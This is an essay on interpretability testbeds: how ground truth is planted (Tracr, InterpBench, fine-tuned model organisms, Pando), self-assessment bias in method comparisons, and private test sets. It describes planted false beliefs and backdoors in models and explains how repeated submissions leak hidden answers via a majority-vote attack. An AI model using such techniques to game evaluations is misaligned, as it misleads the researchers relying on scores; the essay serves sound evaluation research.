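# Who Should Build and Hold Interpretability Testbeds

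## What an interpretability testbed is, and what it means to build and to hold one

An interpretability testbed is a set of AI models, or of tasks on models, with an answer key and rules for scoring. The answer key describes what happens inside each model, which somebody already knows, usually because they put it there. Researchers use testbeds to find out whether interpretability methods can recover those answers. The people who invent the methods sometimes also build the tests, so it matters who makes a testbed, who keeps its answers and who pays for it.

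A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers called weights that a training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Developers choose the training procedure, but this does not determine what the model learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An interpretability method uses the weights, or the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes an input), to infer how the model works or what it hides. Gradient attribution, for instance, measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each word of the input. The logit lens treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one and lists the words they would produce. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many separate "features", which people or language models label.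 Circuit discovery looks for the small group of components, the circuit, that carries out a given task.

All of these produce something a person can read and find convincing, but on an ordinary model nobody knows the true answer to check it against. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several families of interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title comes from a neuroscience study with the same problem, in which standard analyses of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

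Care alone does not solve this. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers closely studied tiny networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. One team worked out the algorithm the networks had learned, a second argued that this account was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

### Three ways to know the answer

The remedy is ground truth, an answer known in advance that a method can be scored against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research without ground truth to inventing a microscope lens and never being able to point it at a familiar shape. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the field still needs a wider suite of networks with known explanations. Builders have three main ways to get such a network, which differ in how much of the explanation the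 builder really knows.

The most certain approach is to write an algorithm directly into the weights. The compiler Tracr does this by turning programs into working transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled model, one layer marks each position 1 if it holds an "x" and 0 if it doesn't, and the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. Of the 14 dimensions in the model's working memory, 12 hold the input and the other two hold the marks and the running fraction, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method locates the fraction correctly.

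Compiled models don't look like trained networks. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own separate space. Lindner and colleagues tried to fix this by training a compression step that makes the variables share space. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer matched the original's. They traced the difference to how the compressed model encoded each item's target position, which meant the answer key was no longer exact. They advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. That seems right, because a method's failure on such a test is informative, but a pass is little evidence that it will work on a large language model.

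The second way is to train a network to follow a circuit chosen beforehand. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers this way, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. During training, they run the network on one input but replace a component's activation with the value it would have had on another input. If the component does the job the circuit assigns to it, the output should change as the circuit predicts, and training penalises any mismatch. Training also penalises any change in the output when they replace an activation outside the circuit, because otherwise the network could do part of the computation there. The resulting weights look much more like those of a normally trained network.

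These circuits are also a little less certain. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit did affect the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that researchers widely regard zeroing as an unreliable test.

The third way is to fine-tune an existing language model, or train it further, until it has a planted behaviour. Researchers call the result a model organism. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. Testing a method on a model organism comes closest to auditing a real system. But the builder knows only what the model does. How the network does it is as unclear as in any other model, so researchers can score a method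 on finding the behaviour but can't check whether it found the right mechanism.

### Pando, worked through

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a testbed of this third kind in *Pando*. Each of its 720 models answers a yes-or-no question about ten fields. In one scenario, the fields describe a car (brand, colour, miles per gallon, price and so on) and the question is whether to buy it. The other two scenarios are about choosing a film and judging whether a request breaks a safety policy.

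For each model, the team generated a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A two-field tree might split first on whether the car is used and then on whether it costs more than some threshold. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about two billion weights, on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions, and discarded any model that followed the tree less than 95% of the time.

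In the test, an agent built from language models receives ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers. It may also receive the output of one interpretability tool run on those ten inputs. GPT-5.1 writes its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that guess to 90 further inputs. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the fine-tuned model's answer. A second score, field F1, measures only whether the written rule names the right fields, and it penalizes both missed fields and wrongly included ones.

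Pando is worth discussing in detail because of its controls. A model with a planted rule will sometimes reveal it when asked, so a tool can look useful even when plain questioning would have worked as well. The team therefore trained a third of the models to give their true reasons, a third to give no reasons, and a third to give false reasons that cite unrelated fields. One control agent sees only the ten examples. Another also sees what the model writes when forced to continue from its own answer followed by the word "because".

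Zhong and colleagues state the logic as an inequality. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Then

best accuracy with *W* − best accuracy without *W* ≤ √(½ · I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the tool still reveals about the answer once the agent has everything else. If the model's own explanation already gives the rule away, that quantity is close to zero and no tool, however good, can show a gain.

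| What the agent gets besides the ten examples | Accuracy, no reasons (%) | Accuracy, true reasons (%) | Accuracy, false reasons (%) | Field F1, no reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
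| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| *No agent: a vote among decision trees that fit the examples* | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

The accuracy figures are uncertain by about two points either way. Where the model gives honest reasons, asking it is more accurate than using any of the tools. Elsewhere, the two gradient methods add about three to five points, and the other tools add nothing reliable. The tools' raw scores may explain this difference. Whether a field belongs to the planted rule explains about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depend mostly on the field being scored.

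The last row is for a simple program that uses the fact that the rule is a tree but never looks inside the model. It beats most of the tools, and on the models with false reasons it scores within 0.2 points of the best tool.

### Five jobs, often one team

Producing a table like that involves five roles. The builder designs the testbed and makes its models and answers. The holder keeps the answers secret, decides who may submit and normally runs the scoring. The entrant is the person or team whose method is being tested. The scorer turns a method's output into a number and chooses which number to report. The holder often does this too, but anyone can do it on a public testbed. The funder pays for the work. Barez and colleagues observe that the field has no widely accepted standards for benchmarks, so the people in these roles decide most questions themselves.

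Each of them could influence Pando at some point between its design and its published scores. Pando's funders include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the UK's AI Security Institute, the trading firm Jane Street and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Nothing in the paper suggests that a funder influenced the results, but before that stage funders affect which testbeds get built.

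Next the builder picked the kind of rule. A rule over named fields suits a method that scores the words of the input, because the score for "price" is the sum of the scores of the words that state the price. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the gradient methods would keep their lead if the rules depended on something the input does not state.

The builder also picked a training recipe, and that choice can affect how well interpretability tools score. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models with seven recipes, tuned so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The tools' scores still varied widely with the recipe. A builder could not easily correct for this, because the recipes ranked differently depending on the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. However, mixing the planted data into the model's original training often made the behaviour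 harder to interpret.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, then retrained 80 of Pando's models on the same rules with a gentler method, which teaches from pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had lost about 14% of the base model's score on a test of chat quality, and retraining recovered much of that loss. The more of its general ability a model recovered, the more the logit lens's performance on it improved. Wang and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and the logit lens was one of nine tools they ran. Still, the result raises the possibility that some of the lens's poor performance in the table is due to how the original models were trained.

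Pando has no holder, so the holder's step is missing. The models, rules and code are all public, so anyone can repeat the work or adjust a method until its score goes up. The team tried a version of this by running a coding agent for about 25 hours and $600. The agent tried 78 variants and gained one or two points over relevance patching. The gain largely carried over to scenarios the agent had not worked on, so it did not come just from fitting the test, but the run shows how cheaply an entrant can try many variants.

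Pando had no outside entrants either. The team ran every method itself, in 18 variants, and reported the best of each family. It had to cut the circuit-tracing output to about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) so that GPT-5.1 could read it, and the inventors of circuit tracing might have cut it differently. But none of the five authors had invented relevance patching, the winning method.

InterpBench is less reassuring on this point, because a technical choice in building it may have favored a method that one of its builders helped to invent. The best score went to ACDC, a circuit-discovery method co-authored by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who proposed the testbed. The paper that introduced ACDC had found it about level with a rival called subnetwork probing, but on InterpBench ACDC won clearly. Gupta and colleagues point to a possible cause. Subnetwork probing depends on gradients, and their models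 had very small ones, perhaps because of how they trained them. However, they also report that another gradient-based method was statistically tied with ACDC. None of this implies bad faith, and they disclosed the facts that raise the concern.

The scorer has the last chance to influence how a tool looks, through the choice of metric. When no reasons are given, relevance patching beats the bare examples by 4.7 points on accuracy and by 16.8 on field F1. Both figures are correct, but the best tool looks like a modest help on accuracy and a large one on field F1. Zhong and colleagues report both, which a team with a method to promote might not have done.

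Other arrangements include the academic Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which takes entries from outside teams, and TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoors hidden in models, in which an agency separate from the entrants did the scoring. But separation takes money and time, and a small field has few people who can build a good testbed and don't already want a particular method to win. Which of the five roles must be separated, and who can fill them?

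## What goes wrong when a small field tests its own methods

Splitting the five roles between different people takes money and scarce expertise, so it is worth doing only if leaving them with one team does real damage. The best measurements of that damage come from computational biology, where researchers write programs to clean up and analyse laboratory data. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a catalogue of more than 1,500 tools for just one kind of data, gene activity in individual cells. As in interpretability, developers often compare their own new tools with rival ones. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* describes this self-reporting as the predominant way of assessing algorithms in biomedicine.

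### The self-assessment trap

*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a series of talks at a genome conference about programs that match short DNA fragments to their place in a genome. Every speaker showed a table in which their own program came first and a program called Bowtie came second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was probably the best of them.

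*The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011), which gave the trap its name, surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods. The researchers' own method won in what the survey calls an unreasonable majority of cases, and no paper presented its method as good but second best. The survey puts much of the blame on journals, because their referees and editorial policies require researchers to compare their algorithm with others, which forces them to be "judge, jury and executioner". Stolovitzky also had an interest, as a co-developer of DREAM, a series of competitions in which organisers set the test and outsiders submit predictions. That interest is a reason to read the proposed remedy with some care, but it hardly affects the count.

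We can't tell from the count alone how much of the winning is bias, because a new method should beat older ones fairly often. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) separates progress from bias in a study of programs that clean up raw data from a microarray, a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. Suppose one team publishes method A, a second publishes method B and reports that it beats A, and a third later publishes method C and compares it with both. The third team wants C to win but has no stake in whether B beats A, so its result for that pair is a neutral comparison, meaning one made by people who developed neither method. Because the second and third teams compare the same two methods, general progress in the field can't explain a difference between their results.

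Buchka and colleagues found 27 relevant studies, which gave them 19 pairs of methods to follow from paper to paper. In a second analysis, they counted each experiment within a paper separately, which gave 28 pairs. A tie counts as half a win in both analyses.

| How often the newer method beat the older one | In the paper introducing it | In later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
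| Counting separate experiments | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win about half the time. They won more often than that even in comparisons run by people with no stake in the result, so they probably were better on average, and their authors probably exaggerated the advantage. Counting whole papers, the newer methods' win rate was 45 percentage points above 50% in their authors' comparisons and 14 points above it in neutral ones, so roughly a third of the apparent advantage remained.

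Buchka and colleagues list several limits of their study. They did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected to find bias. They recorded only which method won, not by how much, and two papers could run the same method inside different data-cleaning pipelines. They couldn't confirm that the "neutral" authors had no friends or favourites among the developers. They also couldn't calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons overlap so much. The 30-point gap is therefore an illustration from one area of biology, not an estimate for interpretability.

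Some of the gap may come from selective publication. If researchers publish only the methods that win, some of the published results will be lucky, even if every team tested honestly. Later comparisons will then look worse because the luck does not repeat.

### How a team comes to win its own test

Self-assessment bias is the advantage a method gains when its authors choose or build the test. It can arise in at least six ways, most of which don't require dishonesty.

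Choosing a favourable metric is probably the easiest way for researchers to make their own method look good. Norel and colleagues found that most papers reporting the best performance used only one or two metrics. When papers used more than two, most methods failed to win on all of them. In interpretability, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, scored twelve methods on detecting whether a text contains a given concept and twelve on steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, came second on detection and second to last on steering. The probe's inventor could have published only the detection result, and every number would have been accurate.

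A team can also choose the data. Norel and colleagues describe authors who report performance in the niche where their method does best, and Buchka and colleagues say people tend to test on the kinds of data they already know. In interpretability, a team also chooses the model and the layer. Wu and colleagues' own steering method, ReFT-r1, almost matched LoRA, a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning, at layer 10 of a small model (0.633 against 0.637 on a scale from 0 to 2). At layer 31 of a larger model, it was well behind (0.401 against 0.580). They published the results for all four layers they tested, but a team that had tried only layer 10 would have reported a more favorable result in good faith.

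Uneven tuning can also bias a comparison. Most methods have settings, and researchers know which settings suit their own. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* says researchers must put a similar amount of effort into tuning their own method and its rivals, but admits that "similar" is hard to define. Of the 152 papers in Cao and colleagues' review that introduced a new method, only 22 tuned the methods they compared. The other 130 ran them on default settings, which can favor the new method because its developers choose its defaults while looking at the comparison.

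Bug fixing works in a similar way and is harder to see from outside. When a new method gives a terrible result, its authors suspect a bug and look for it, but Buchka and colleagues point out that the same people are likely to accept a terrible result from a rival method. The published paper wouldn't show readers that this had happened.

### The best of several

Authors also try many variants of a method and report the one that did best. The effect of this is easy to calculate. Suppose a team has 20 variants, all equally good, and each gives the right answer on 70% of models in the long run. The team scores every variant on a testbed of 100 models. The standard error of one score, which is roughly how far luck moves it from the true value, is

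√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046.

If the variants' errors are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

expected best score ≈ 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.046 ≈ 0.79.

So the team would report 0.79 for a method whose true accuracy is 0.70. If a competing method with a true accuracy of 0.75 were scored once on 100 models, and its errors were independent of the first method's, it would get the lower score about three times in four.

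Real variants are rarely independent. They share most of their code and tend to succeed and fail on the same models, so their scores are correlated and the best one stands out less. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected best score to 0.76, and 0.9 lowers it to 0.73. Using 1,000 models instead of 100 also reduces the excess, to about three points even for independent variants.

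This is probably why the coding agent that tried 78 variants on Pando gained so little. An easy precaution is to choose the variant on one part of the data and score it on another. Wu and colleagues did this when they set the strength of each steering method. They tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, chose the best using five instructions, and reported the score on the other five.

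### Planting what the method looks for

Unlike tests on natural data, a testbed with ground truth contains what its builder chose to put in it, and that choice will suit some methods better than others. Simply Statistics criticises statisticians for often assessing their methods on simulated data, because simulations are easy to tweak. A model with a planted behaviour is a simulation in this sense. Pando's rules over named fields may have helped the gradient methods, and the way a builder trains the models can also bias a test, as it may have done for ACDC on InterpBench.

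Builders can favor their own methods without meaning to. Someone who believes that models store concepts as directions in their activations will invent methods that look for directions, and will also plant directions when asked to build a realistic test. The methods can then score well because the testbed rests on the same belief, so a high score is weak evidence that ordinary models store concepts this way.

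### What secrecy fixes

Keeping the answers secret fixes some of these problems. If the holder also limits how often entrants may submit, they can't score 20 variants themselves and submit the luckiest. They can't pick convenient data either. *Gene Expression Prediction by Soft Integration and the Elastic Net*, which describes a winning entry in a DREAM competition, values the contest for this reason, and adds that it is objective only as long as the answers stay hidden. After that, anyone can adjust an algorithm to fit them.

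Even when the answers are secret, the builder still chooses what kind of structure to plant and which metric to use. Secrecy also doesn't ensure that every method gets equal tuning and debugging. A holder that runs every method itself can still take more care over one of them, and hidden answers make this harder for outsiders to notice. Letting outside teams enter evens out the effort, because each team tunes and debugs its own method. Competitions usually combine outside entrants with secret answers, so it is easy to credit secrecy with evening out the effort too. If the holder also enters a method, the answers are not secret from the team that most needs to be kept from seeing them. *Toward better benchmarking*, on competitions in cancer genomics, therefore has an impartial group of scientists both run the contest and withhold the final test data.

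### RAVEL

Two well-known interpretability testbeds show these problems. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find where a model stores one attribute of an entity, separately from the entity's other attributes. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each.

Take the continent of Paris. The method first picks out a part of the model's activations that it says encodes the continent. The scorer then runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces that part with the value it has when the model reads a sentence about Tokyo. If the method was right, the answer changes from Europe to Asia. The scorer makes the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak". Here the answer should still be French. The Cause score is the share of replacements that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso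 score is the share that leave the other attributes alone. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

Replacing all the activations would give a Cause score near 1 and an Iso score near 0, and replacing nothing would do the opposite. So an average score of 0.5 requires no insight into the model.

The winner was Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It extends a method from work led by Atticus Geiger, one of the RAVEL team. During training, that method makes replacements like the ones above and adjusts which directions in the activations it replaces until the model gives the desired answer. MDAS trains for both halves of the RAVEL score at once. Several competitors, including sparse autoencoders, never train on replacements. They produce features by other means, and a simple classifier then picks the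 features that seem to match the attribute.

The metric is defensible because replacing the part of a model said to store a fact should change that fact, and it is hard to think of a more direct check. Huang and colleagues also reserved some cities and prompts for testing, and they gave the same two-part training to a competing technique that selects individual neurons. But MDAS was trained on the same operation that the metric scores, so its win is good evidence that training on replacements makes replacements work, and weaker evidence that MDAS describes the model more accurately than its rivals do.

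*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) went further by training a second network to decide which words and which directions to replace, and it reached the highest score on RAVEL. Three of RAVEL's five authors were on the team, and one of the two quantities the network was trained to optimise was success on RAVEL. Sun and colleagues openly worried that such a powerful method might add new information to the model instead of finding what was already there. The network was also given both the attribute the prompt asked about and the attribute it was supposed to change, which made it trivial to score well. The team masked part of the prompt to prevent this and restricted the network in other ways. These precautions were sensible, but they depended on the team policing itself. Testing on a secret set of cities would not have exposed the shortcut, because it works on any city.

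Other benchmarks have since adopted RAVEL's scoring rule. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes its own version of the test, and *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses RAVEL as one of its tasks. On that task, alignment search finds a meaningful signal in the middle layers, while replacing the whole set of activations fails to separate the attributes. The fact that other researchers chose to adopt the test counts in its favour, but a metric chosen by the inventors of one method now helps to rank methods in several benchmarks.

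### AxBench and its critics

AxBench is a harder case, because its builders' own method did well but the headline finding was still unflattering to that method. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts automatically written labels for the features of Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept, so results on the detection test could be checked against known answers. The steering test has no known answers, so another language model rates each output 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluently it reads. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply.

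ReFT-r1 learns from 144 example texts per concept and is trained for both detection and steering, the two tasks AxBench measures. On detection it came third of twelve, in a statistical tie with the two methods above it. On steering it came fifth of twelve with an average of 0.543, behind prompting, which came first with 0.894, and three kinds of fine-tuning. Several of the same authors had earlier developed one of those, LoReFT. Among the methods that steer by editing activations, ReFT-r1 was far ahead of the next best (0.239) and of sparse autoencoders (0.165).

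Wu and colleagues did several things to limit their own advantage. They concluded that steering through activations, including their own method, remains far behind prompting. Neel Nanda, a co-author of Gemma Scope, advised them on choosing features. They also warned that the poor result for sparse autoencoders was partly due to the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas.

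The replies focused on that weakness. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on what the model writes, while others strongly affect the output. Arad and colleagues gave each feature an "output score" by turning it up sharply during a neutral prompt and checking whether the model became more likely to produce the words associated with that feature. They then dropped the low-scoring features and ran AxBench's steering test on the rest, using the larger Gemma model.

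| Steering score (0 to 2) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Sparse autoencoder, from AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun by Arad and colleagues, best features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

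Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct against the AxBench figures, but a good part of it appeared before they filtered anything. Compared with their own rerun on all features, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable language-model judge. Either would be a problem for the comparison with rival methods, because they copied those methods' scores from AxBench and did not rerun them. Filtering also removes the concepts attached to the weak features, so the methods are no longer scored on the same concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier to steer towards, prompting and ReFT-r1 would have done better on them too.

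The second reply contains some evidence for that suspicion. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) discarded the automatic labels and wrote a procedure that matches features to the tags people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best-ranked matches that passed their filters. On several forums, sparse autoencoders then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting stayed ahead. It also improved, possibly because simple tags make clearer prompts than convoluted automatic labels. When they inspected the judge's ratings, they found outputs that matched the requested topic but still received 0 for it. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods.

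Both replies are also self-assessments, because each team introduced a way of selecting features and then reported how well sparse autoencoders do on the features it selected. To their credit, Arad and colleagues published the results for all the cut-offs they tried, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept one of their two layers out of all tuning. All three teams found that prompting beat sparse autoencoders, so that conclusion looks safe. The ranking of sparse autoencoders against ReFT-r1 or LoRA looks unreliable, because it changes with the labels and no one has run all the methods on the same good labels. The first reply appeared within about four months. The dispute was possible only because Wu and colleagues had released their data, so keeping a testbed secret would prevent some corrections of this kind.

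### Who builds and who holds

| Testbed | Builder | Holder | Answers | How a method by the builders ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Huang and colleagues | None | Public | MDAS came first |
| AxBench | Wu and colleagues | None | Public | ReFT-r1 tied for first on detection and came fifth of 12 on steering |
| InterpBench | Gupta and colleagues | None | Public | ACDC, which one builder had co-invented, came first, in a statistical tie with a rival |
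| Pando | Zhong and colleagues | None | Public | The winner, relevance patching, was not the builders' invention |

In three of the four testbeds, a method by at least one of the builders came first or tied for first on some measure. Four cases prove little, and people who develop good methods may also be good at building testbeds. But nobody withholds the answers to any of these testbeds, so they lack even the protection that secrecy can give.

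The funders don't seem to favour particular methods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported both AxBench and the reply by Arad and colleagues.

The overlap between people is closer. Four of RAVEL's five authors are among the eight authors of AxBench, and three of those four also worked on HyperDAS. AxBench acknowledges the lead author of HyperDAS for feedback at weekly meetings. RAVEL's fifth author, Mor Geva, is a senior adviser on the field survey by Barez and colleagues. These ties make a truly neutral comparison hard to arrange, because the people best qualified to run one have often written a paper with somebody whose method is in it. The ties are not improper, and a small field can hardly avoid them.

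The models overlap as well. AxBench, both replies to it and Pando all use Gemma 2, in versions with roughly two or nine billion weights. Wu and colleagues explain that they needed access to the model's internals and preferred models that already had sparse autoencoders. Gemma Scope included some for a version with 27 billion weights, but these had no public list of concepts, so they stopped at nine billion. Most of these researchers cannot access the internals of the most capable models, because the developers do not release the weights. Of the 17 affiliations on the survey by Barez and colleagues, only one, Anthropic, is a company that trains such models. That is a crude indicator of who works on interpretability, but it fits the general picture of a field in which many researchers work outside the leading companies and few can check whether a method still works on the most capable models.

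### The case for letting developers build

Method developers can reasonably argue that nobody else knows enough to do the testing. Building RAVEL required people who knew how to replace part of a model's activations without breaking the rest. Running AxBench meant getting more than a dozen methods to work, each with its own settings. AxBench also relied on labels that other people had produced automatically, and these turned out to be the weakest part of the test. An outsider with no favourite method might have made more mistakes of this kind and been less able to find them.

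Neutral comparisons in biology give this argument some support. Cao and colleagues found that papers devoted purely to benchmarking compared a median of ten methods, while papers introducing a new method compared four. The benchmarking papers also showed more often how much the scores varied. But 99 of the 130 benchmarking papers ran the methods on default settings, which may treat every method equally without showing any of them at its best.

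But this argument only justifies having developers design testbeds. Deciding what to plant in a model and how to recognise it takes expertise, while keeping an answer key, counting submissions and publishing every score takes much less. Knowing a method well also doesn't qualify its inventor to decide when rival methods have had enough tuning. Developers of competing methods could share the design work, as Nanda did in a modest way by advising on AxBench. Or a team could publish a testbed without entering its own method, and leave the next team that uses the testbed to score that method, much as the third team in Buchka and colleagues' scheme settles whether B really beats A.

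## Keeping the answers secret: how private test sets work and fail

A team that publishes a testbed without competing on it removes one conflict of interest, but anyone can still tune a method to the published answers. The usual remedy is a private test set, whose items or answers entrants never see, so only the holder can compute scores. Machine-learning competitions have relied on private test sets for years, but these sets are harder to run in interpretability because the methods need the test model's weights.

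### What a test model gives away

In a medical competition, the holder can send out scans and keep the biopsy results, so an entrant who guesses that a tumour is malignant can't confirm the guess from the scan. But an entrant given a model with a planted behaviour can test guesses by experimenting on the model. Someone who suspects that it tends to bring up submarines can ask it a hundred questions about navies and count how often submarines come up. If the builder fine-tuned a public model such as Gemma 2, the entrant can also subtract the original weights from the new ones to narrow down where the change lies.

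So a patient entrant could work out much of the answer key by hand. This is legitimate, but the score is supposed to measure a method, and the holder can't tell whether a correct answer came from a sparse autoencoder or from a person trying many prompts.

### Three ways to submit

Organisers can choose among three designs, which differ in what leaves the holder's computers.

The option that needs the least computing power from the holder is to let entrants study a public model and upload a finished result, such as a list of the components that form a circuit. The holder runs the model on hidden prompts with everything outside the proposed circuit switched off, checks whether the output is preserved, and posts a score. The private splits of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark work roughly like this. Because only the prompts are secret, the holder can detect a circuit that fits the public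 prompts too closely but can't tell whether it is the true one, since nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary public model. The holder also can't rerun the method on another model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the same limit in competitions where entrants upload only labels, so the organiser can't retrain their systems on different data.

In a sequestered evaluation, entrants upload a program instead. The holder checks the code, runs it offline on hidden models, and returns the score. TrojAI does this with software containers. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems pick up new skills, follows the same principle for its private tasks, because a submitter's machine could store any tasks sent to it. Little information gets out besides the score and any error messages. Error messages can reveal details of the hidden models, but entrants need them to fix crashes.

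The holder must spend computing and staff time on this security. For example, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs puzzle competitions for AI systems, has its staff verify outside entries. They audit the code for anything that logs data or calls unknown services, and they expect the program to start with one click and finish within 12 hours. They cap running costs at $10,000 per submission and reimburse entrants up to $2,500.

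A sealed run also rules out some methods. A researcher can't step in during the run to follow a hunch, and the program can't call a commercial language model, which many current tools, including Pando's agent, need to label features or write up a finding. If the holder allows such calls, evidence about the hidden models goes to another company. ARC Prize accepts this risk for one of its hidden sets, which it calls "semi-private". It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data and acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway.

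The last option is to keep only the answer key secret. Entrants download the models, study them however they like and send their findings to the holder, who marks them. This suits slow methods and methods that depend on human judgement, and it costs the holder almost nothing to run. But the holder can't take the models back. Once somebody works out the answers and shares them, those models are useless as a secret test, so the holder should plan on new ones for every round.

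A holder can combine the last two designs by giving entrants one set of models, then rerunning the leading methods on a few models it never released. *Continual-ARC* uses its private tasks in a similar way, verifying a result by rerunning the code that produced it. This check wouldn't work for an interpretability team that had relied on prompting by hand, because there would be no program to rerun.

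### How scores leak answers

All of these designs give entrants a score, which reveals information about the answers. Suppose a holder has *n* hidden models, and entrants submit a list of yes-or-no answers about whether each one contains a backdoor. The models are a random sample, so an entrant's score differs somewhat from the accuracy they would have on an endless supply of similar models.

If entrants fix all *k* submissions in advance, a standard bound limits the damage. The chance that any of the *k* scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

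2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*).

Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*) ).

The error therefore grows very slowly, as √((ln *k*)/*n*). With ten thousand submissions, the margin of error is less than twice what it is for a single one.

The bound fails once entrants can see earlier scores before choosing their next submission. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the models. The entrant submits *k* lists of coin flips, some of which score above half by luck. The entrant then discards the lists that scored below half, takes a majority vote among the rest for each model, and submits the result.

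This works because every surviving list is slightly better than chance. With 100 models, a surviving list is right about 54 times on average instead of 50. Each vote is therefore biased towards the truth by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. Adding *k* votes multiplies this bias by *k* but the random noise only by √*k*, so the ratio of bias to noise, and with it the final list's advantage, grows like √(*k*/*n*) until the score approaches 100%.

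In the table, the figures for fixed submissions are upper limits on the error with 95% confidence, while those for the majority vote are approximate averages.

| Submissions | 100 models: fixed in advance | 100 models: majority vote | 1,000 models: fixed in advance | 1,000 models: majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 20 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 22 | 36 | 7 | 14 |
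| 1,000 | 23 | 46 | 7 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 50 | 8 | 46 |

On new models, the majority-vote list would still be right only half the time. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The ranking showed a strong improvement, but the same list stayed at chance on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding the published scores helps little, because Blum and Hardt's result holds for any rounding step up to 1/√*n*, which is ten percentage points on a test of 100 models.

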